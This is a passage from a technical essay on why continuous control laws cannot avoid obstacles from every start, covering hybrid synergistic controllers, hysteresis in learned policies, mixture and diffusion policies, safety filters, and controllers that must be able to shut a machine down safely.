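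V_q(x) − min_p V_p(x) ≥ δ,

where q is the current mode. This is the rule that Casau, Sanfelice and Silvestre (2023), in *Robust Synergistic Hybrid Feedback*, describe.

The current potential never rises between switches, and each switch lowers it by at least δ. If it starts at V₀, the system switches at most V₀/δ times. The rule forces a switch at any unwanted stopping point, so the system cannot stay there and ends up at the goal.

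For a body that turns about a fixed axis, with θ now its heading relative to the target, one such pair is

V₊(θ) = 1 − cos(θ + ½(1 − cos θ)) and V₋(θ) = 1 − cos(θ − ½(1 − cos θ)).

Both functions are zero only at the target heading, θ = 0. V₊ peaks at about 132°, where V₊ = 2 and V₋ = 0.9, a gap of 1.1. V₋ peaks at about −132°, with the same gap.

If δ = 0.5, the controller switches from V₊ to V₋ at headings between 64° and 162°, and from V₋ to V₊ between −64° and −162°. In the 36° range around the opposite heading, it keeps its current mode. A heading error of up to 17° therefore can't cause endless switching.

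Functions with different unwanted points can still fail to be synergistic. In *Synergistic Potential Functions for Hybrid Control of Rigid-Body Attitude*, Mayhew and Teel consider modified trace functions, a widely used class of potentials for rotations in three dimensions. Some of these functions share only the target as a critical point, yet no selection of them is synergistic. They instead smoothly distort the space of rotations to change the functions' critical points. The term ½(1 − cos θ) does something similar for a single axis.

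In *Further results on synergistic Lyapunov functions and hybrid feedback design through backstepping*, Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel (2020) prove that the method is general in principle: if any hybrid controller of a broad class stabilises a target, then a synergistic family with matching feedback laws exists for it. They allow the gap to vary from state to state. They also extend a controller that commands velocities to one that commands forces or torques.

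### A potential that rotates around the obstacle

Wang and Tayebi use a single potential with an adjustable variable, for systems whose action enters linearly. The variable can change continuously between jumps, which gives the designer more freedom than a fixed list of modes would.

They apply the method to a point robot that commands its velocity in a plane with one round obstacle. The starting point is an ordinary potential V₀(p), which is half the squared distance to the goal plus a term that rises without limit near the obstacle. It has a saddle directly behind the obstacle. The controller evaluates V₀ as if the robot had moved around the obstacle's centre by an angle θ, and adds a penalty:

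V(p, θ) = V₀(robot's position rotated by θ) + γθ²/2.

Here θ is a variable in the controller's memory and doesn't describe the robot's position. The robot and θ both move downhill on V. The controller also jumps θ to a chosen value whenever that would lower V by at least δ.

In the simulations, the obstacle has a radius of 2 metres and its centre is 5 metres from the goal. The controller can set θ to 0.2 radians, and δ is 0.0365. At the saddle, jumping to this θ lowers V by more than 0.16, which exceeds δ, so the controller must jump. The rotated potential slopes there, so the robot moves off the line behind the obstacle, and θ then returns to zero.

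Wang and Tayebi start the robot 12 metres from the goal. The robot stops behind the obstacle without the jumps, but reaches the goal with both versions of the hybrid controller. The paper gives the obstacle's centre as (0, 5) and the start as (12, 0), which would leave the direct path to the goal clear. A centre at (5, 0) fits the reported result.

In the first version, the jump in θ changes the commanded velocity by about 12 metres per second, partly because the simulation uses a high gain. The second version smooths the action by adding a variable that quickly follows the term that jumps, so the velocity changes continuously even though the memory still jumps. This smoothing reduces the guaranteed gap to 0.0036, about a tenth of its former value, so the controller tolerates less error.

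### Many obstacles and awkward shapes

A controller that records a side for each of M pillars has 2^M modes, or 1,024 for ten pillars, but a point robot in a flat room never needs more than two. In one mode, the designer leaves out a narrow strip of floor running north from each pillar until it meets another pillar or the wall. In the other mode, the strips run south. If the northern strips don't touch the southern ones or the goal, each remaining region is connected and has no holes, so a continuous law can take the robot to the goal from anywhere in the region without leaving it. A robot on a northern strip in the first mode switches to the second and never needs to switch back.

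The difficulty is that each of these two laws requires a map of the whole room. Practical designs therefore usually handle obstacles one at a time, with a mode for heading to the goal and others for getting around the nearest obstacle:

- Cheniouni, Berkane and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation*, treat a single ball in any number of dimensions. From every start, the robot takes the shortest path around it.
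- *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) covers several ellipsoids. The controller can leave the original stabilising law unchanged on as much of the free space as the designer wants, so it intervenes as little as a good safety filter.
- *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024) allows convex obstacles of any shape, and the robot does not need a map in advance. The gaps between obstacles must be wider than the robot.

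A U-shaped wall is topologically the same as a round pillar, but a robot inside the U must first move away from the goal to get out. *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) cites a hybrid design for non-convex obstacles that Tayebi and co-authors published in 2024.

More recent work adds modes to safety filters. *Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers vehicles that must keep moving forward, so braking alone cannot keep them safe. Even a vehicle that can reverse may get stuck when it does. The filter therefore has two candidate barrier functions for each obstacle and a mode that selects between them.

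*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) notes drawbacks of earlier hybrid designs. One design surrounds the unsafe set with a shell that can be much larger than necessary. Another works only for certain obstacles with flat faces.

### Adding hysteresis to a learned policy

Policies trained by reinforcement learning can have the same weakness as a hand-written law that jumps. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) demonstrates the failure in two small tests and then corrects it by adding memory.

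The first test uses PPO, a standard training method, to train a policy that moves a point around a circle to a target. The policy moves the point clockwise from the upper half and anticlockwise from the lower half. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, a point that starts opposite the target is still near there after 4 seconds.

In the second test, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed and chooses among five sideways speeds to avoid an obstacle. The training method is DQN, which scores each option and picks the best. With the same level of noise, a vehicle that starts directly in front of the obstacle crashes into it.

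The correction has the following steps:

1. Train a policy as usual.
2. Find the critical points, where small changes in the state send the system in opposite directions, and divide the states into two parts along them.
3. Extend each part across the dividing line by running the system backwards in time under that part's policy.
4. Continue training a separate copy of the policy on each extended part.
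5. Combine the two policies with a memory that switches only when the system leaves the current policy's part.

On the circle, running the system backwards for half a second produces an overlap of about 47 degrees. In simulations of both tests, the hybrid controller reaches the target from all five starts, in either initial mode. De Priester and colleagues argue that the second round of training takes no more computation than the first, because each copy starts from the trained policy and no longer has to learn an abrupt change of direction.

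They require the overlap to be wider than the noise, but it should be wider than twice the noise if errors can go either way. The circle test easily meets this stricter condition. In the obstacle test, the simulations show only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, while errors of up to 0.1 in either direction require an overlap wider than 0.2.

The method also assumes that each retrained policy keeps the system in its own part. De Priester and colleagues check this only in their simulations. If both policies sometimes left their parts, the controller could switch back and forth forever, no matter how wide the overlap is.

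### The price of a memory

The designer has to know something about the obstacle, though not always its exact shape. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) describes a vehicle that searches for the source of a signal while avoiding an obstacle. The designer needs to know only a ball that contains the obstacle and is far enough from the source. A ball larger than necessary keeps the vehicle out of safe space, and if the source lies inside the ball, this design does not apply.

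The controller also needs information about which way its actions push the machine. In a simulation from *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024), the standard synergistic controller fails to reach a target behind an obstacle because it lacks this information. The paper proposes a modified hybrid controller that reaches the target.

The action usually jumps when the mode changes. With V₊ and V₋, a switch at 162° changes the turning rate from about 0.7 radians per second in one direction to 0.8 in the other. These jumps are less frequent than chattering, and a designer can smooth them, but smoothing uses up some of the gap.

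Finally, the designer must verify the laws and the switching rule together, because two laws that are each stable alone can still send the system back and forth between their regions. The proof must show that the number of switches is limited and that sensor errors never leave the controller in a state where its rules allow it neither to continue nor to switch.

Learned components make this harder. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) combines a hybrid controller with a learned map from camera images to the robot's position, and describes robustness guarantees for hybrid controllers as "far from trivial". With a learned map, the overlap must be wide enough to tolerate the map's largest error, including on images unlike those in its training data.

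## What do the theorems imply for neural-network policies?

Most neural-network policies that output an action are continuous, so the limits on continuous feedback laws apply to them regardless of training time or data. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) examine these limits for policies that learn to collect reward while avoiding forbidden states. They call a policy bifurcated if its action jumps at some states from one manoeuvre to another, for example from steering left around an obstacle to steering right. They argue that many driving tasks require such a policy.

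### Two theorems about continuous policies

Zou and colleagues consider a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a time T at which the system must be in the goal set. They call a set of states contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the safe set. This is weaker than the usual definition, which requires the whole set to shrink to a point.

Their infeasibility theorem assumes that the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous. If the goal set is contractible in their sense and the start set is not, the policy fails from some start, either by leaving the safe set or by missing the deadline. The proof uses the loop argument with a deadline in place of stability. If the policy succeeded from every start, the whole loop of starts would lie in the goal set at time T, where it could shrink to a point.

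A common deadline also rules out the unstable law that always moves the robot anticlockwise around the pillar. When the robot starts just past the goal, the closer it is to the goal, the longer its lap takes, so no single deadline works for every starting position.

The suboptimality theorem compares a continuous policy with the best plan for each start. Suppose the best plan passes an obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others. If the start set and the goal set are each connected, a loop can follow a left-hand trajectory to the goal set, cross that set, return along a right-hand trajectory and cross the start set to where it began. This loop surrounds the obstacle, so no continuous policy can produce all the best plans.

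A continuous policy may still be safe if it passes the obstacle on the same side from every start. Zou and colleagues illustrate such a policy, although they write in their abstract that a feasible policy must be bifurcated whenever the obstacle-free space is not simply connected (meaning that some loop in it cannot shrink to a point). The theorem also requires the starts to surround the obstacle. If they don't, continuity may only make some routes longer. For example, suppose an obstacle blocks 2 metres on either side of the centre line and the policy always passes on the right. A car that starts 1 metre to the left must then move 3 metres sideways, instead of the 1 metre needed to pass on the left.

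Because the theorems cover only loops, they do not apply to a drone that must avoid a floating ball. The space outside the ball is simply connected, so the obstruction there involves a sphere of starting points rather than a loop.

The topological argument behind policy bifurcation predates Zou and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to identify the mechanism. Koditschek examined the topological limits of robot navigation in 1987, and Bhat and Bernstein published the loop argument for a general class of state spaces in 2000. Sanfelice and colleagues designed switching controllers for obstacle avoidance in 2006, and de Priester and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2022. Zou and colleagues cite none of this work. They contribute a version of the argument with a deadline and a limited set of starting states, a statement about optimality, and a training method.

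### What the driving experiments show

The training method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), trains the network to output a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, with a probability for each. The mean of each distribution is a candidate action, and the car executes the more probable candidate. Each candidate varies continuously with the state, but the executed action jumps when the other candidate becomes more probable.

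Standard training often makes such a mixture concentrate on one manoeuvre. To counter this, MUPO adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for covering every good action, and fades the term out during training. It also limits the network's Lipschitz constant so that neither candidate approximates the jump with a very steep curve.

Zou and colleagues compare MUPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and DSAC, a variant that learns the distribution of future reward instead of only its average. They use two simulated tasks:

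- In Bypass, a stationary obstacle stands on the car's path, and the car must go around it and return to the path.
- In Encounter, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car must cross before or after it.

In Bypass, all three policies steer left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, SAC and DSAC blend the two manoeuvres and drive almost straight, while MUPO switches abruptly between them. In Encounter, the policies accelerate if the car starts well ahead and brake if it starts behind. Again, only MUPO switches abruptly between the two.

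In evaluations from random starts, MUPO and DSAC earn similar rewards, and all the policies appear to satisfy the safety constraints. MUPO and DSAC differ when the Bypass car starts at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the centre line. MUPO steers to one side or the other, but DSAC's steering changes only gradually across these starts and violates the safety constraint. In a test with a wheeled robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, the continuous policy avoids a square obstacle when the robot starts to either side but hits it from a central start. The bifurcated policy avoids the obstacle from all of these starts.

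These tests do not satisfy the hypothesis of the infeasibility theorem. The starts in Bypass are positions across a road, all on the same side of the obstacle, so they contain no loop around it. In Encounter, they are positions along a road. The experiments show that SAC and DSAC learned to pass on both sides and then failed in between, not that every continuous policy must fail. A policy that always passes on the left, or one that always yields to the other vehicle, would be continuous and would be safe wherever the car has enough room to carry it out.

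If the car lacks that room, a simpler argument rules out every continuous policy. Suppose the car must keep moving forward and starts too close to the obstacle to cross in front of it. Then it must pass on the left from the leftmost starts and on the right from the rightmost ones. Under a continuous policy, the car's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its start, so it hits the obstacle from some start in between. Zou and colleagues do not show that their starts are this close.

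MUPO's policy is discontinuous and has no memory, so small sensor errors could, in the worst case, keep the car switching between the two manoeuvres until it hits the obstacle. Adding hysteresis, as de Priester and colleagues did, would prevent this.

### How wide is the dangerous band?

Suppose a policy's steering angle must be at least +a on the left of the centre line and at most −a on the right, and let L be its Lipschitz constant with respect to sideways position. Between the nearest two positions where it meets these requirements, its output changes by at least 2a. Since it changes by at most L for each metre, the distance between them satisfies

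width ≥ 2a/L.

Inside this band, the policy does not steer decisively in either direction. With a = 0.1 radians and L = 10 radians per metre, the band is at least 2 centimetres wide.

A smoother policy has a wider band. If a designer limits L to 1 radian per metre to reduce the effect of sensor noise, the band is at least 20 centimetres wide. For the band to be narrower than 1 millimetre, L must exceed 200 radians per metre, and a sensor error of 1 millimetre could then change the steering angle by 0.2 radians.

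A car that starts in the band doesn't always crash, because it may leave the band in time. As an example, take a car with 2.5 metres between its axles and a policy that steers away from the centre by 10 radians per metre of offset, up to 0.1 radians. For small angles, an initial offset y₀ grows with the distance s travelled as

y(s) = y₀ cosh(2s),

where s is in metres. From 1 millimetre off centre, the car leaves the band after about 1.5 metres. It fails if the obstacle is too close for that, and from the exact centre it always fails.

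The following table is for starts spread evenly over a road 4 metres wide. The first column gives the distance the car can travel before it must be steering at 0.1 radians to miss the obstacle.

| Distance to spare | Approximate width of failing starts | Chance that 1,000 random starts all miss them | Tests needed by repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 cm | 0.7% | 8 |
| 1 m | 5 mm | 26% | 10 |
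| 2 m | 0.7 mm | 83% | 13 |
| 5 m | 0.002 mm | more than 99.9% | 22 |

Random tests therefore find the problem only if the car starts close to the obstacle. Zou and colleagues similarly say that earlier studies overlooked the problem because the starting states that lead to failure make up a tiny fraction of the state space.

A directed search finds failing starts easily. The tester takes one start from which the car passes on the left and another from which it passes on the right, then tests the midpoint. If the car passes from there too, the tester keeps the half of the interval whose ends still lead to different sides, and repeats. Because the policy is continuous, every such interval contains failing starts. Each test halves the interval, so halving the width of the failing set adds only one test. The last column gives the maximum number of tests needed after the first two.

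A low failure rate in random tests therefore doesn't protect a policy against someone who can choose the starting position. Someone who can push the car or disturb its sensors while it moves can do more harm, because they can also keep the car in the band.

### Sampled time and random actions

Sample-and-hold control does not remove the obstruction. If the policy is continuous, the held action depends continuously on the measured state, and so does the position the robot reaches at any moment before the next measurement. A loop of imaginary robots therefore remains unbroken and cannot cross the pillar. A simulator that checks for collisions only once per step can miss a collision, because a robot that moves 2.5 metres in one step can jump over a pillar 2 metres wide.

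Many training methods use random actions. SAC, for example, computes an average action and a spread from the current state, then adds random noise scaled by the spread. The loop argument still applies if we give all the imaginary robots the same sequence of random numbers. For each fixed sequence, the action again varies continuously with the state, so the loop cannot reach the goal without crossing the pillar.

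However, different noise sequences can make different starts fail. This is why the noisy controller that Elamvazhuthi analysed can reach its goal with probability one from every start, even though some start fails under each noise sequence. With a fixed deadline, some starts have a greater than zero chance of failure, because under every noise sequence an arc of starts with positive length misses the deadline or crashes.

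### Policies that choose among several actions

A mixture policy can avoid the obstruction because its choice of component can change discontinuously. If the probability of going left changes gradually from 0.49 to 0.51, a controller that always picks the more probable route switches routes abruptly. A controller that picks routes at random can also send two neighbouring robots in opposite directions, even if both use the same random number.

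A random choice helps only if the controller keeps to it for long enough. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from an obstacle that is 2 metres wide. It moves forward at 1 metre per second and sideways at the same speed, picking left or right with equal probability. If it chooses once, it ends up 3 metres to one side and misses the obstacle. If it chooses again every 0.1 seconds, most of the sideways steps cancel, and it runs into the obstacle about 96% of the time. A trained policy would normally favour the nearer side once the robot has drifted off centre, which reduces this risk.

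Diffusion and flow policies transform random noise into an action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) analyses such policies when they learn from demonstrations containing several valid actions for the same observation. At a given state, the policy is a map from noise to actions. If this map has a small Lipschitz constant, it cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated groups of actions. To cover many groups, it must either change sharply between some noise values or produce actions that lie between the groups.

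A similar band estimate applies to a diffusion policy's map from noise to action. Suppose left and right mean steering angles of at least +0.1 and at most −0.1 radians, both directions are equally likely, and the map's Lipschitz constant is 10 radians per unit of noise. Then noise values that produce left are at least 0.02 units from those that produce right. With standard Gaussian noise in any number of dimensions, at least 0.8% of actions fall between left and right. If the map is also continuous in the state, the loop argument applies to robots that share the same noise. A diffusion policy is therefore more flexible than a policy that outputs a single average action, but it does not jump between actions as a mixture can.

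Latent-variable policies use an internal code to select among actions. Datres and colleagues show that this code must carry enough information to distinguish the groups. For two equally likely routes that the policy must reproduce without error, that is at least log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training often penalises information in the code, and they prove that the amount available falls at least in inverse proportion to the strength of a common penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the policy can no longer distinguish the routes.

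An energy-based policy gives every possible action a score and executes the one with the lowest. The score can be smooth even though the selected action jumps. For example, with the score

E(y, u) = (u² − 1)² − 0.1yu,

the best action u is close to +1 for small positive y and close to −1 for small negative y. At y = 0 the two are equally good. Finding the lowest score can take a lot of computation, and a method that only searches near the previous action may miss the jump. The controller then keeps its old route beyond the dividing line, like one with hysteresis but without a designed threshold.

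### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations can contain both routes around an obstacle. If a network minimises the average squared difference from the demonstrated actions, its best output at a state with two equally common routes is their average, which points at the obstacle. This failure occurs at a single state and does not depend on continuity, but policies with several modes can avoid it too.

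Demonstrations that pair the same observation with different actions may be rarer than their prominence in the literature suggests. Datres and colleagues find little evidence of them in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where networks that output a single action remain competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), which tests the design choices behind diffusion and flow policies, describes the reasons for those policies' success in control as still unclear.

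Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give another reason why smooth policies can fail, even if the expert always uses a single smooth strategy. They construct tasks in which the learner sees only demonstrations and does not know the dynamics. Every smooth, deterministic, memoryless imitator then makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, up to a limit that depends on the imitator's smoothness. This happens even though small disturbances to the system die out, with or without the expert in control.

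The construction uses two possible machines with two state variables each. The demonstrations show how the expert responds to errors in the second variable, but never an error in the first. Once the imitator copies the expert's response, each step multiplies an error in the first variable by either

1.4 + a or −0.9 + a,

depending on the machine, where a is the imitator's own response to that error. (These are the values for one choice of the construction's parameter.) The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. The error then grows by 15% per step on both machines, or by a factor of more than 1,000 after 50 steps. Always choosing zero action would keep both machines stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

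This problem is not topological, because an imitator that knew the dynamics could avoid it. A continuous policy can't get around a pillar from every start, even with perfect knowledge. However, some of the same remedies work for both problems. Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitators can escape this construction if they respond non-smoothly, remember past states or use randomness that depends on the state. For example, a policy with memory can observe how the machine responds to one action and infer which machine it is controlling.

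In simulations of the construction, a diffusion policy does better than a network trained on squared error, and executing sequences of four or eight actions without new measurements helps further. The squared-error network's errors in operation increase during training even as its errors on held-out demonstrations fall. But for machines that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks on which the error grows exponentially for every type of policy, however flexible. Ordinary imitation can work well if the demonstrations cover a broad enough range of states.

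### Can a safety filter cost nothing?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent trains with a perfect safety filter, the best policy it can learn earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest set in which it can remain safe. This result seems to contradict the limits on filters.

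Every policy behind the filter executes only safe actions, so its value cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so that policy has the same value with or without the filter. The optimal value with the filter therefore equals the optimal value among safe policies.

The results are compatible because their assumptions differ:

| | Topological limits on reaching a goal | Theorem of Oh and colleagues |
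|---|---|---|
| State space | its shape matters | a very general space, whose holes play no role |
| Policy and filter | together form a continuous law | may jump, and the policy may act at random |
| Time | continuous | discrete steps |
| Objective | reach and stay at a stable goal from every safe start | maximise discounted reward |

In the room with the pillar, the theorem allows a policy whose output jumps on the line behind the pillar. The objective also matters, because a reward for arriving at a goal region does not require the robot to stay there. A continuous law can make the robot circle the pillar forever and pass through the region on every lap, though a robot that starts just past the region takes much longer than necessary to reach it.

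Average reward can also hide the obstruction. A continuous policy can get arbitrarily close to the best average over random starts by narrowing the band of starts in which it hesitates. But the theorem's guarantee of near-optimal reward applies to every safe start, including those in the band. A training method that uses only continuous policies may therefore never find one that meets this guarantee, even if the average reward looks excellent.

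The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers agents that train and operate with the same filter. It does not apply when an engineer adds a filter to a policy after training. Such a policy has not adapted to the filter, unlike the policies that Chen and colleagues trained. The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm would converge without a filter, which deep reinforcement learning generally does not guarantee.

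They test the idea with a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In one task, the robot must reach a goal in a walled square with four pillars. In another, it must follow a circle quickly without touching the walls. One filter simulates each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepts the action only if the robot can still stop safely. With this filter, the robot has no safety violations during training in any of the five runs per task. Its final reward matches or exceeds that of SAC without a filter and of CPO, a method that limits the expected number of violations. A second filter, which uses a learned estimate of safety, allows some violations but fewer than either alternative.

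These results support the claim about average reward. The experiments do not test for narrow bands of starting positions that lead to failure, because the robot starts at random positions.

A filter can also have memory. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) verify that a filter will find a safe action in every state when states and actions are continuous. Their method also covers rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on looping. But even if every state has a safe action, a continuous policy may not be able to select one everywhere, as the earlier example with two separate ranges of safe actions showed.

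### Filters that learn from camera images

For some tasks, engineers cannot write down the safe set as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, consider a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their latent safety filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state.
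2. A world model predicts how an action changes the latent state.
3. A classifier, trained on labelled images, gives a positive score to safe latent states and a negative score to failures.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a value for each latent state, which is the lowest score on the best possible future trajectory, and learns a fallback policy that tries to keep this score high.

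The filter outputs the task policy's action while the value is positive and otherwise switches to the fallback. In a simulated task with cluttered objects, it reduces safety failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. The filter's output generally jumps when the value crosses zero. The method assumes that the world model's dynamics are bounded but not that they are Lipschitz continuous, so it doesn't guarantee continuity.

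The fallback can keep the arm safe but stop it from lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces LatentCBF, which instead looks for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. This requires a value that changes gradually as danger approaches. A classifier trained only to separate safe images from failures tends to give almost the same score to every safe state and then drop abruptly, so it provides little warning.

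They prove that the value's Lipschitz constant L_V is at most

L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}, provided that γL_f < 1.

Here L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's score, and L_f limits how far apart the dynamics can move nearby states in one step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the distant future counts. A smooth score therefore guarantees a smooth value. The bound does not imply the converse, that a smooth value requires a smooth score, although the experiments suggest that smoothing the score helps.

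The condition on γ is restrictive. If nearby states can move apart by 5% per step, γ must be below about 0.952. The discounted value approaches the true safety value only as γ approaches 1, so for such a system the bound stops applying before that limit.

LatentCBF penalises steep changes in the classifier's score and trains the value function on actions from both the task policy and the fallback. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduces the largest change in the score during one step by 86%. With the penalty, the filter's corrections are on average 45% smaller than those of a switching filter with the same value function. Neither filter allows a collision in 100 trials, while the unfiltered policy is safe in 41% of them.

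In 60 trials with the real robot arm, the unfiltered policy lifts the bag without a spill 38% of the time. The switching filter prevents all spills but has the same success rate, because the arm often stops without lifting the bag. LatentCBF also prevents all spills and raises the success rate to 80%.

Despite its gentler corrections, LatentCBF may be a discontinuous feedback law. On the robot, it samples thousands of actions, discards those that fail the safety test and selects the remaining one closest to the task policy's action. If the safe actions form separate groups, a small change in the image can make the selected action jump from one group to another. The filter also switches to the fallback policy if no sampled action passes. The limits on continuous laws therefore don't automatically apply to it, but neither do the guarantees for carefully designed switching controllers. Its designers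 don't claim a formal safety guarantee, because the latent state, world model and value are all learned approximations.

Learning a latent state does not remove the physical obstruction. If the encoder, policy and filter are all continuous, the action still varies continuously with the robot's position wherever the camera image does. The loop argument applies to positions in the room, whatever shape the latent space has. The latent state may also fail to capture the features that determine safety, and *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a latent safety controller can then produce unsafe behaviour.

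*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a continuity argument to guards that rewrite prompts for language models, assuming that the space of prompts is connected. Text is discrete, so continuity restricts such a guard only if prompts are represented as points in a continuous space and the guard is required to act continuously on that space.

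## What do the results imply for a controller that must be able to shut down?

Operators sometimes need to stop a machine in the middle of its task, but without power a drone falls and a crane may drop its load. Such a machine needs a safe resting state, where it can stay still without causing harm. A controller is shutdown-compatible if it pursues its task but can bring the machine to a safe resting state from any state the machine may reach. The term is not standard. Conclusions below that carry an author's name are published, and the others are short derivations from published theorems.

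### One resting place

Suppose the robot in the round room patrols the floor around the pillar and may rest only at a charging dock at (3, 0). Shutting down then means reaching the dock from wherever the robot is. By the loop argument, a continuous law that makes the dock stable fails on a set of positions that joins the pillar to the wall, so every lap crosses that set.

The designer can give up part of the floor instead. The earlier law with dθ/dt = −sin θ fails only on the line directly behind the pillar. If the task controller keeps the robot at least 10 centimetres from that line, the stopping law works from every position the robot can occupy. From the edge of the forbidden strip, a robot on the circle of radius 3 comes within 10 centimetres of the dock in about 8 seconds. However, the robot can no longer patrol in full laps.

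Some machines can stop anywhere for a while but can stay stopped in only one place. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, but then it has to land. If it has a single landing pad and flies on all sides of a tower too tall to fly over, it has the same problem as the patrolling robot.

### Stopping anywhere

The obstruction disappears if the machine may rest at any safe position. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use a braking vehicle as their first example. The vehicle has position s and speed v, can change its speed at a rate of at most u_max, and must not pass the position C. For a vehicle moving forward, the function

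h = C − s − v²/(2u_max)

is the distance left over after full braking. With u_max = 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20. A state with h ≥ 0 is one from which the vehicle can still stop in time.

The same idea works in the room with the pillar for a robot whose controller sets its acceleration. Here a state counts as safe if braking in a straight line stops the robot before it hits anything. Lowering the robot's speed shortens its braking path without changing its direction, so the slower state is safe too. Reducing all speeds steadily to zero therefore shrinks the safe set onto the resting states, so the two sets have the same holes, as a stable set and its basin must.

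Full braking until the vehicle stops is not quite continuous, because the action jumps when the speed reaches zero. The designer can smooth the jump by making the braking force proportional to speed below, say, 0.5 metres per second. This lengthens the stopping distance by 2.5 centimetres. Below that threshold, the speed falls by a factor of 2.7 every tenth of a second, and a parking brake can bring the vehicle to a complete stop.

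A wheeled robot that commands its speeds directly can also stop anywhere, by setting them to zero. Its inability to move sideways still matters in two ways. If something pushes the stopped robot towards an obstacle, a continuous law may be unable to steer it back from every edge of the safe set, as with the camera robot. The robot may also be unable to settle where its operator prefers. Kvalheim and Koditschek prove that if a continuous law with unique trajectories makes a smooth, connected and bounded set of the robot's states asymptotically stable, that set must be a circle, a cylinder, a torus, a Möbius band or a solid region.

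Suppose the operator wants the robot to stop anywhere along a 10-metre kerb, facing along it. These resting states form a line segment, which is not on the list, so no such law exists. If the robot may face any direction, each position along the kerb has a circle of possible headings, so the resting states form a cylinder and the theorem no longer rules out a continuous law.

### One law with two possible endings

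A designer may want a single control law that selects between the task and shutdown. For example, an engineer might train one network to finish a delivery if the battery and motors allow it, and otherwise to bring the robot to rest at a depot. The state then includes battery charge and motor temperature as well as position.

Suppose the law is continuous with unique trajectories, and both the delivery point and the depot are asymptotically stable. If the trajectory from some state reaches the delivery point, so do the trajectories from all states close enough to that state. The basin of the delivery point, which is the set of states that lead to it, is therefore open, and so is the basin of the depot. The two basins don't overlap, and a connected set (one in a single piece) can't be split into two non-empty open parts. So if the safe set is connected, some safe states lead to neither the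 delivery point nor the depot. This argument applies to any connected safe set, with or without a pillar.

The simplest example has a single state variable x, with rest at −1 and the task goal at 1:

dx/dt = x − x³.

A machine that starts at a positive x converges to the goal, and one that starts at a negative x converges to rest. A machine that starts exactly at 0 stays there. Solving the equation shows that x²/(1 − x²) grows by a factor of e² per unit of time, so a machine that starts a small distance d from 0 takes about ln(1/d) − 0.55 time units to reach a distance of 0.5 from 0.

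| Starting distance from 0 | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.4 |
| 0.000001 | 13.3 |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.1 |

Starting a thousand times closer to the dividing point lengthens the delay by only 6.9 time units, so long delays are rare. If the starts are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about 1 in 38,000 is still within 0.5 of the dividing point after 10 time units. However long the deadline, though, starts close enough to the dividing point will miss it.

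Other continuous laws have the same kind of delay. If the closed-loop velocity has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t. A machine that starts at distance ε from a state that leads to neither ending therefore needs a time of at least ln(d/ε)/L to get a distance d inside either ending's basin.

The designer could try to remove the gap by letting the machine rest anywhere on one side. Suppose dx/dt = 0 for x ≤ 0, with the old law for x > 0. Every starting state now leads to rest or to the goal, but positive starting states take as long as before. The resting states are also no longer stable as a set, because the slightest positive push makes a machine resting at 0 resume its task, which is dangerous if people believe it is off.

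### Buridan's principle

Computer designers met the same problem in circuits. Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that no physical mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies over a continuous range. The argument assumes only that the mechanism's later state depends continuously on its starting state. The principle is named after the fable of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

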